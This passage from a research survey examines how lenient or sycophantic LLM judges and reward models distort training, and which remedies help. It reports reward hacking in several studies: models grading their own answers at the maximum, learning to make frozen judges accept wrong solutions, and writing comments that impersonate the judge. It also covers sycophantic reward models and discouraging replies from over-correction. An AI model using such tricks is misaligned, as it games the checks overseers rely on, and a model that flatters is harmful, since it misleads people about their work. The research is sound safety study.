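A strict filter also throws away correct answers. JudgeLM-7B discards 78 of them in the example, and Mistral-7B discards 12. If the discarded answers come mainly from difficult questions, the new model will train on easy ones. Gupta and Joshi report a checker that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

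Giving doubtful answers less weight sometimes works better than discarding them. Another study in the survey trained a model on the majority answer among its own attempts. Weighting the votes by a checker's verdicts improved on plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, even though only 25% to 39% of the answers the checker accepted were right. Using the same checker as a hard filter made the results worse.

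### When the output is feedback on someone's work

So far, the judge has only had to assess what the model wrote. Now suppose the model is learning to write feedback on essays. The judge reads a student's essay and the model's review, then scores the review for accuracy. To do this, it must also make its own assessment of the essay.

Take the essay on driverless cars that deserves a 2 out of 6. The model writes three reviews, which would lead a reader to expect marks of 2, 3 and 4. Suppose the judge gives a review 10 points, minus 2 for every point by which the implied mark differs from its own estimate:

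| Mark the review implies | Score from a judge that rates the essay 2 | Score from a judge that rates the essay 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 |

The lenient judge rates the flattering review as accurate and rewards it. It rates the honest review as too harsh, so training makes honest reviews less likely. This can happen even if the judge adds exactly two points to every essay, an error that would cancel if it were scoring the essays themselves. When it scores reviews, the error changes which review looks accurate and so reverses which one gets rewarded. Asking the judge to compare the two reviews directly wouldn't help, since it would still pick the flattering one.

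For these reviews, the judge's equivalent of TA − FA is negative, so in Rad and colleagues' model, accurate reviews would gradually disappear. The trained model would end up flattering essays about as much as the judge overrates them.

This can happen even if flattery never transfers to judging. Any cause of leniency will do, including a simple failure to notice missing evidence. Transfer would add a second step, because a developer might use the new, more flattering model as the next judge. Suppose that each generation would overrate essays by b₀ points anyway, and that each point of flattery it learns adds k more. Then

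next judge's leniency = b₀ + k × current judge's leniency

When b₀ is 1, leniency stays at one point if k is 0. If k is 0.5, it rises to 1.5 points, then 1.75, and settles at 2. If k is 1, it grows by a point each generation until the marks reach the top of the scale. The transfer experiment proposed earlier would help measure k.

The nearest evidence comes from essay editing without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), GPT-3.5 repeatedly revised essays and scored them. Its scores for the original essays were similar to human scores, but it scored its revisions much higher than people did, though the gap was not statistically significant in every setup. A language-model judge outside the revision process stayed close to the human scores, so using a model as a judge doesn't fully explain the gap. The study shows how a model's revisions and its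 scores for them can together diverge from human opinion, but it didn't test whether the judge would reward flattering reviews.

A judge may also reward flattering reviews because it favors flattering prose, even when it correctly rates the essay a 2. Developers would need a different remedy for this, because giving the judge the teacher's mark should help if it overrates the essay but may not if it favors a warm tone.

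Two comparisons could show whether a lenient judge favors flattering reviews because they are warm or because it overrates the essay. Researchers could show the judge reviews that imply the same mark but differ in warmth. If it chose the warmer ones, it would be rewarding flattering prose. They could also show it equally warm reviews that imply different marks, and separately ask it to mark the essay. If it chose the review that matched its own inflated mark, the problem would be its estimate of the essay's quality.

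There is already some evidence that judges prefer flattering prose. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, judges preferred sycophantic wording in replies to opinionated questions, where there was no submitted work to overrate. OpenAI's GPT-4o update may have rewarded flattery in a similar way, through users' thumbs-up ratings instead of a judge's verdicts.

### What a reward model inherits

Uniform leniency is unlikely to carry over into a reward model. Training usually depends on the difference between the scores of two replies, and adding a point to every score leaves that difference unchanged. A preference for one kind of reply over another can carry over, and this could include a preference for praise.

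Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such preferences in ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and Llama-based models to words about individual achievement, such as "success". The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction training.

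The researchers then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on the same preference data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but then stopped shrinking. Roughly 100,000 or more pairs removed most of the difference between Gemma and Llama, but not the difference between either of them and a third family, Qwen. A gap also remained in another team's models after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team deliberately preserved more of the original language model during training.

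This makes it plausible that a reward model built on a flattering assistant would favor flattery. The evidence is indirect, because Christian and colleagues measured values in one-word answers, not praise or leniency. The inherited differences also came largely from pretraining, whereas an assistant learns much of its habit of flattery later. A habit learned from a few thousand feedback examples might fade faster than those differences.

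Whatever the source, current reward models do favor agreement with users. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, four recent and one older. For each model, they kept only questions on which it gave the correct answer the highest score. They then added the user's own suggestion to the question and checked whether the model now favored the answer that the user had suggested:

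| Reward model | Agreed when the user was wrong | Agreed when the user was right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 72.2 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 58.5 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 41.3 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 40.9 points |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% | −3.1 points |

The last column shows how much each model's agreement depended on whether the user was right. The AllenAI model almost always agreed with a correct user, but it also agreed with a wrong one more than half the time. All five models had ranked the right answer first when the user made no suggestion, so missing knowledge can't fully explain why they agreed with wrong users.

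The proposed fix removes a bias from the reward model's internal activity. The researchers compute a direction p for a feature such as answer length, in the same way as a steering vector, and scale it to length 1. They then replace the activity h with

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

where p · h measures how far h points along p, and α sets how much of that component to remove. With α = 1, nothing remains in that direction.

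The method reduced biases related to answer length, expressed uncertainty and answer position. On a general test of reward models, average accuracy stayed within a point of its original 70.1%. But the method didn't solve sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong users also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks. This is presumably because the models use some of the same internal information to recognize a correct suggestion.

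Fein and colleagues also found that rewards varied with how much a text resembled a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but some for individual language models were between 0.2 and 0.4 in size, either positive or negative. This kind of leniency wouldn't cancel out when a preference pair contains answers from two different models.

None of these tests used feedback on a person's work. A reward model that gives high scores to responses agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a factual question may or may not give high scores to an overgenerous review.

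### Self-rewarding runs that stalled

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated the self-rewarding method with Mistral-7B-Instruct. After each round, GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers:

| Round | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
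|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.1% | 23.5% |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% |

The raw win rate rose in every round, so a developer who looked only at that would have seen steady progress. But after the first round, the corrected win rate fell almost back to where it had started. The answers had meanwhile become 85% longer.

The model was poor at telling good answers from bad ones. This was probably a bigger problem than general leniency, which raises both scores in a preference pair and so cancels out. On a standard set of preference pairs, the model judged only about 60% correctly, even with ties excluded. A related model built from the base version of Mistral-7B scored about 50%, no better than guessing, and its corrected win rate also ended close to where it began.

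The researchers improved the method by comparing the model's verdicts with a second set of preferences, inferred from how DPO had changed its answers. They trained the two sets to agree and used only the pairs where the two matched. The corrected win rate for Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 22.1% to 35.0% over three rounds. This suggests that making the model better at telling good answers from bad can fix a failing self-rewarding run, though training for agreement could also make both sets of preferences wrong in the same way.

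Self-reward fails most directly when a model writes both an answer and its grade, then receives the grade as its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) shows that always giving the top grade then earns more reward than honest grading, regardless of the answer's quality, and reports grade inflation in its experiments. Subtracting a group average doesn't prevent this at first, because the outputs with the most inflated grades still receive the most reward and become more common. The model stops learning once every grade is at the maximum.

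Zhou and colleagues' model graded its own answers in a separate step, so training didn't directly reward it for giving high grades. Its grading could still change, because the same weights produced both the answers and the grades.

Models can also drift when their rewards come from a majority vote among their own answers instead of a judge. In one run described by Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising.

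### Self-judging that worked

The best counterexamples to these failures are some self-judging models that improve a great deal despite being lenient. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B on 4,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a test with marking criteria written by physicians. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and decided which criteria each one met.

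Qwen3-32B was a lenient judge of its own work. Before training, it gave its answers to the hardest HealthBench questions an average score of 0.288, while the stronger GPT-4.1 gave them 0.147. Training on its own verdicts raised its score from GPT-4.1 to 0.500, above the 0.462 reported for GPT-5. When a fixed copy of Qwen3-32B was the judge instead, the final score was lower, at 0.446.

The cancellation argument predicts this. Doubling the scores doesn't matter if better answers still score higher than worse ones. The model's agreement with physicians about which criteria an answer met also didn't decline during training, so there was no sign that it judged more generously as its answers changed.

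These results call for caution because the final judge was another language model using the same criteria, so it would miss any fault that the criteria missed. The answers also became much longer, and their communication quality fell as they became less concise and clear. The study covered only medicine, where physicians had already specified what a good answer should contain, and such a list rarely exists for feedback on something like a business plan.

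Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, had Qwen 2.5 7B judge its own solutions to math problems without seeing the correct answers. The judge was a frozen copy of the original model, so it couldn't become more lenient during training. On Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, the model improved by about 20% with the best of four judging prompts, as much as with an exact checker. With the other three prompts, it found ways to make the judge accept wrong solutions.

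On simple integration problems, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong solutions and rejected about 10% of right ones. That gives a TA − FA of about 0.8, and the model kept improving, although false acceptances gradually became more common. In a further experiment, the model also wrote its own practice problems. It reached 43% on a university integration contest, 8% better than before, and then leveled off. The researchers think the frozen judge had come to limit further improvement.

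A judge can be weaker than the model it trains. Simonds and colleagues also used GPT-4o, which scored 42% on the contest, to judge a model that scored 50%. The trained model reached 67% and was still improving when the experiment ended. GPT-4o was also much harder to fool than the smaller judge.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that when a model's own confidence serves as the reward, the reported improvements may come partly from test questions that were already in its training data.

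The successful judges had something definite to check. A judge can verify an integral by differentiating it, and may be able to apply a physician's criterion just by checking whether an answer mentions a particular warning. A judge scoring a review of an essay first has to decide how good the essay is, and leniency directly affects that decision. Success in mathematics or medicine is therefore weak evidence that self-judging would produce honest feedback.

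## Making a judge stricter without making it harsh

A developer whose judge passes too much faulty work can tell it to reject more. The judge will probably reject more sound work too, and it may be no better at telling sound work from faulty work.

Suppose a lenient judge assesses 100 essays, half of which should pass, and the developer then adds a strict instruction to the prompt:

| | Judge passes them | Judge fails them |
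|---|---|---|
| **50 faulty essays** | 18 before, 6 after | 32 before, 44 after |
| **50 sound essays** | 48 before, 36 after | 2 before, 14 after |

The false acceptance rate falls from 36% to 12%, which looks like a large improvement to anyone who tests the judge only on faulty work. But the judge made 20 mistakes before and still makes 20. In Thakur and colleagues' model, the rate of false acceptances plus the rate of false rejections is

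(1 − Pc) × P+ + (1 − Pc) × (1 − P+) = 1 − Pc

so changing only P+, the tendency to say "correct" when in doubt, trades one kind of mistake for the other. A better remedy raises Pc. It might cut the accepted faulty essays to 6 while still passing 48 of the sound ones.

A remedy therefore has to be accurate on both good and bad work. High overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one of the two. In the test set for *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, 52 of 62 attempts at a task had failed. A rule that marked every attempt as a failure was right 84% of the time, more often than any of the language-model judges.

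### Stricter instructions

Detailed prompts can make judges stricter without making them more accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answer in the prompt. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were false acceptances. With long instructions, examples and a step-by-step procedure, the share fell to 52.4%. Accuracy hardly changed, so false rejections must have replaced most of the false acceptances that disappeared.

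Loosening a judge's instructions makes it more lenient. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that a more lenient rubric changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and at least 99% of the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe".

The rigor notes and strict personas described earlier also made some models reject sound work. Steering a model towards a Judge or Skeptic role reduced its agreement with users' opinions, but nobody has shown that it leaves verdicts on sound work unchanged.

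Telling a judge of computer-using agents to check that the task is finished might help more than telling it to be strict. *OSReward* (2026) compares such judges by how many successes and how many failures each one recognizes. Most were lenient, and the best recognized both about equally well. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task. The paper doesn't test whether the more specific instruction helps.

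### Feedback examples with accurate praise

The most direct way to address flattering training data is to replace it. A developer could take essays with trusted marks, write comments on them, and keep only the comments that let teachers guess the mark.

The top rating on Vennemeyer and colleagues' scale is a useful target. It requires praise to be specific, proportionate and supported by evidence, and the reply to stay honest even when criticism is uncomfortable. It also allows for the user's expected ability, so comments for beginners should state the standard they use.

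Honest feedback can be popular. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes a writing assistant that combines praise for particular achievements with criticism. Participants rated the balance between the two more highly than any other aspect of its feedback. These ratings don't establish that the praise matched the quality of the writing.

The new examples should include strong praise for strong work. If they only correct flattery, the model may learn to be negative. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes this problem with factual questions. When a user tentatively suggested the right answer after a model had answered wrongly, models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy examples accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections.

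*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that several methods for reducing sycophancy can also make models less willing to accept good evidence, even when training targets both behaviors. Giving in to pressure and accepting good evidence seem to use overlapping parts of the network. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, models that adopted fewer of users' claims also adopted fewer claims from other sources, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models. The result in *Room to Reconsider* (2026) is more hopeful, because the two behaviors moved together only when a model had no room to finish reasoning. These studies all tested factual answers, so they only suggest what might happen with essays.

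Another approach trains the model to ignore what the user wants to hear. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs a plain question with a version in which the user favors a wrong answer. One version of the method trains the model to answer the second question as it answered the first. For feedback, the pair could be an essay with and without "I wrote this". This should reduce any extra leniency towards users who say the work is theirs, but it would preserve the leniency the model shows everyone, because the training target is the model's own comment on the essay without that line.

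If flattering data made the judge lenient, accurate examples address the cause. The closest supporting evidence is still Chu and colleagues' experiment with good and bad comments, which doesn't isolate the effect of flattery.

### Limiting what flattering data teaches

A developer may want to keep a dataset of flattering feedback because it also teaches useful skills, such as commenting on an essay's structure. Two methods are meant to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait from such data.

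In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction to the training examples asking for the unwanted trait, such as "Praise this essay far more than it deserves". The developer removes the instruction after training. The instruction already makes a flattering comment likely, so fitting the example requires less change to the model's general behavior.

*Preventative steering* does something similar inside the network. During training, the developer adds a steering vector for flattery to the model's activations. The vector supplies the flattery, so the weights don't need to change to produce it. After training, the developer removes the vector.

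Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, compared the two methods, mostly on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on answers that showed a trait, and another model then scored the trait in its new answers from 0 to 100. The results for sycophancy were as follows:

| Defense during training | Sycophancy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 94.1 |
| One fixed inoculation prompt (average over nine prompts) | 5.6 |
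| Inoculation prompts drawn at random from a set of three | 41.1 |
| Preventative steering at strength 1.5 | 56.2 |

The prompt generally has to describe the trait. When the training data showed an "evil" character, neutral or random prompts left at least 95% of the trait in place. So a developer who hasn't noticed that a dataset is flattering can't expect much protection from the prompt.

Strong defenses can also stop a model from learning harmless habits. One experiment used "evil" training answers written in capital letters and checked whether the model still learned to use capitals. Without a defense, 99.4% of its text was in capitals. That fell to 54.8% with three inoculation prompts and 50.8% with steering at strength 2. Stronger settings blocked nearly all of the evil, but also blocked the capitals. A strong defense against flattery might similarly stop a model from learning to give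 useful comments.

The methods' effects differ more when a model already has the trait, as many assistants do with flattery. Grant and colleagues took a moderately evil model and trained it further on the same kind of data. Compared with training with no defense, steering lowered the model's trait score by 28.2 points, while single inoculation prompts lowered it by 4.8.

To see why, they measured whether training pushed the model's activity towards the trait:

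C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

Here L is the error in predicting the training text, and −∂L/∂h is the change in activity that would reduce it fastest. A positive C means a push towards the trait. For the evil data, C was 0.0122 with no defense, 0.0023 with inoculation prompts and −0.0214 with steering. So the prompts mostly removed the push, and steering reversed it.

This is only part of the explanation. Forcing the push to be negative nearly prevented the trait in a short training run, but removing the push entirely made almost no difference. The prompts also made the evil text easier to predict, lowering the average error from 3.70 to 3.36, which fits the idea that the prompts account for the trait.

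No one has shown that either defense makes a judge less lenient. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), adding a sycophancy feature during training made the model less sycophantic afterwards, but its refusal of harmful requests didn't consistently change. Similarly, reducing flattery might not reduce leniency.

### Telling the model how lenient its evaluator is

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, kept the faulty rewards but told the model about them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning to check users' answers to one-digit addition problems. Each imaginary evaluator had a suggestibility s, which determined the reward:

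| User's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. When it was above 1, approving a wrong answer received a higher reward than rejecting it. If the values were evenly spread, the average reward for the two choices would be the same, so a model that wasn't given s would have no incentive to reject wrong answers.

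The method adds a label to the prompt that gives the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage. The model can then learn to approve wrong answers only when the evaluator is suggestible. For the final test, the researchers set the label to 0%, which was stricter than any label used in training.

With labels, wrong approvals averaged 21.6% over nine runs, compared with 47.9% without them, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Randomly shuffled labels didn't help. Results varied widely between runs. Six learned to follow the label, and three remained sycophantic.

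The method seems to pass the two-sided test. The original model's wrong approvals (47.4%) and accuracy (52.6%) add up to 100%, which suggests that the approval figures are shares of all answers. If so, false rejections rose only from about 0.6% to 4.6%, while false approvals fell by 26 percentage points.

One-digit sums are a favorable case, because the model almost certainly knows the right answers. A label can't help a judge that fails to notice missing evidence in an essay. The method may also not undo all the damage from bad data. In a second experiment, on politically slanted writing, labels raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the model had scored 82.0% before any of this training.

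A developer could label feedback examples by how generous each rater is, train the judge on them, and then ask it for a strict rater's verdict. This would address the cause of the leniency by changing what the judge learns from flattering data, but the developer would need to know which raters were generous.

### Better evidence for the judge

Fixes applied when the model is judging don't undo what it learned from flattering data. Better criteria and reference answers can still improve its judgments, but hiding who wrote a response or rescaling the scores mostly masks the effect of that data.

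The over-crediting study worked on the criteria. The researchers started with a generic rubric and had a 7-billion-parameter model judge customer-service agents' attempts at tasks with known outcomes. A model then read the misjudged cases, along with the true outcomes, and rewrote the rubric. The researchers kept the version that agreed best with the outcomes on a separate set. On 62 new attempts, the results were:

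| Instructions | Failed attempts accepted (of 52) | Successful attempts rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 9 | 8 |
| Rewritten rubric | 6 | 8 |
| Generic rubric and four labeled examples | 17 | 7 |
| Fail everything | 0 | 10 |

With the rewritten rubric, the judge accepted a third fewer failures without rejecting more successes. In one of the three additional failures it caught, an agent had announced a successful booking after the booking tool returned a payment error. But three cases are too few to rule out chance, and on a shopping task false acceptances fell only from 23 to 22. The judge was still poor, recognizing just two of the ten successes. Rewriting the rubric required 111 attempts with known outcomes and about 200 judging calls, but each verdict afterward needed only one call.

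Essays have no outcome that can be checked automatically, so an expert's marks would have to serve instead. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt for getting a model to turn an expert's scores for short stories into a rubric for a weaker grader.

Reference answers make judging easier, but a judge that has one can still be lenient. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, at least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were false acceptances under every design, even though it was always given the correct answer. Another Gemini model had written the answers it judged, so the leniency may partly have been bias towards a related model. The study had no condition without reference answers, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

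For code, a developer can show the judge what happens when the program runs. Farrag gave reviewers the results of running the examples in each program's specification. False rejections fell by 1.5 percentage points and false acceptances by 0.5. With corrected labels, however, false rejections fell by only 0.4 points, which may have been due to chance.

Farrag also tested a filter that requires a reviewer to propose a fix when it rejects a program. The filter runs the original and the fixed program, and overturns the rejection if they behave identically or if the fix fails where the original works. It reduced false rejections of Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6%, but it also overturned 11 correct rejections of faulty programs.

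Hiding the author's identity from the judge is easy and should prevent leniency that comes from politeness to the author. It can't remove leniency that the judge also shows to strangers, and the judge may still favor writing in its own style.

### Correcting the marks afterwards

If a developer knows how often a judge accepts right and wrong work, the developer can correct its overall pass rate:

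share that is really right = (pass rate − FA) / (TA − FA)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using a sample that people have also judged to estimate how often a judge accepts wrong answers and how often it accepts right ones. The Claude reviewers, for example, accepted 59% of wrong patches and 91% of right ones. If they accepted 75% of a new batch, the estimated share of right patches would be (0.75 − 0.59) / (0.91 − 0.59), or 50%.

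The correction is sensitive to small errors when a judge is poor. Here, a change of one percentage point in the pass rate moves the estimate by about three points. The developer can use the correction to estimate how many accepted patches are wrong, but not to identify them, so a report can be accurate while every faulty patch stays in a training set.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) finds that language-model judges recognize valid work well but invalid work badly, and that ordinary voting isn't enough to correct this. Its proposed correction again uses a small set of work with known labels.

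Some forms of calibration can change individual verdicts. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a pairwise judge's confidence separately for different groups of answers, such as those from the judge's own model family. The paper reports less bias and better predictions of people's preferences.

Calibration also depends on accurate human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the human labels contain errors, the estimated rates measure agreement with the labelers, not correctness. If the teachers who mark the sample are too generous, calibration will make the judge match their generosity.

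Fein and colleagues tried to make reward models agree less with users who were wrong by changing the models' internals, but this tended to reduce agreement with users who were right as well.

### Adding a critic

When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards, the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's leniency. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried to prevent this by having a critic argue against each answer before the judge decided. They trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to write both the solutions to mathematics problems and the critiques, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. If a solution earned a reward of r, its critique earned 1 − r.

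The researchers measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes both kinds of error into account:

MCC = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

where a and b are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and c and d are the same numbers for wrong answers. A perfect judge scores 1 and guessing scores 0. In the essay example, the strict instruction changes the MCC only from 0.63 to 0.61, while the better remedy raises it to 0.84.

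Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. The model learned tricks such as writing comments that impersonated the judge, which eventually appeared in almost every solution. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training with an exact answer checker reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

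The larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so a method that relies on stopping at the right moment is risky.

Debate can also make a judge too harsh. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they left less room to explain subtle errors. Even with these limits, the critic learned to quibble about ambiguous wording, and telling it to confirm correct solutions didn't stop it. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations. Training was also slower, partly because half of each batch went to the critic.

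Debate limits the damage from a lenient judge without removing the leniency. It might work less well for essays, where a critic can find fault with almost any piece and there is no final answer to check.

### Colder replies from a less sycophantic model

Over-correction may already affect deployed models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 compares it with Sonnet 4.6 in about 2,900 simulated investigations per model. Another Claude model scored the results. Sonnet 5 showed less sycophancy, defined as unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas. But it gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which were excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

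Anthropic says the two changes are "potentially linked". People who tried the model before its release also described less sycophancy and a cooler tone in personal conversations. The company doesn't report an experiment that isolates the cause, and many other things changed between the two models.

A model can sound discouraging without judging harshly. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet 5 rarely found fault with sound arguments unless it had a note asking for rigor. To find out whether a less flattering model has become a harsher judge, a developer would have to check its verdicts on sound work as well as the tone of its replies.
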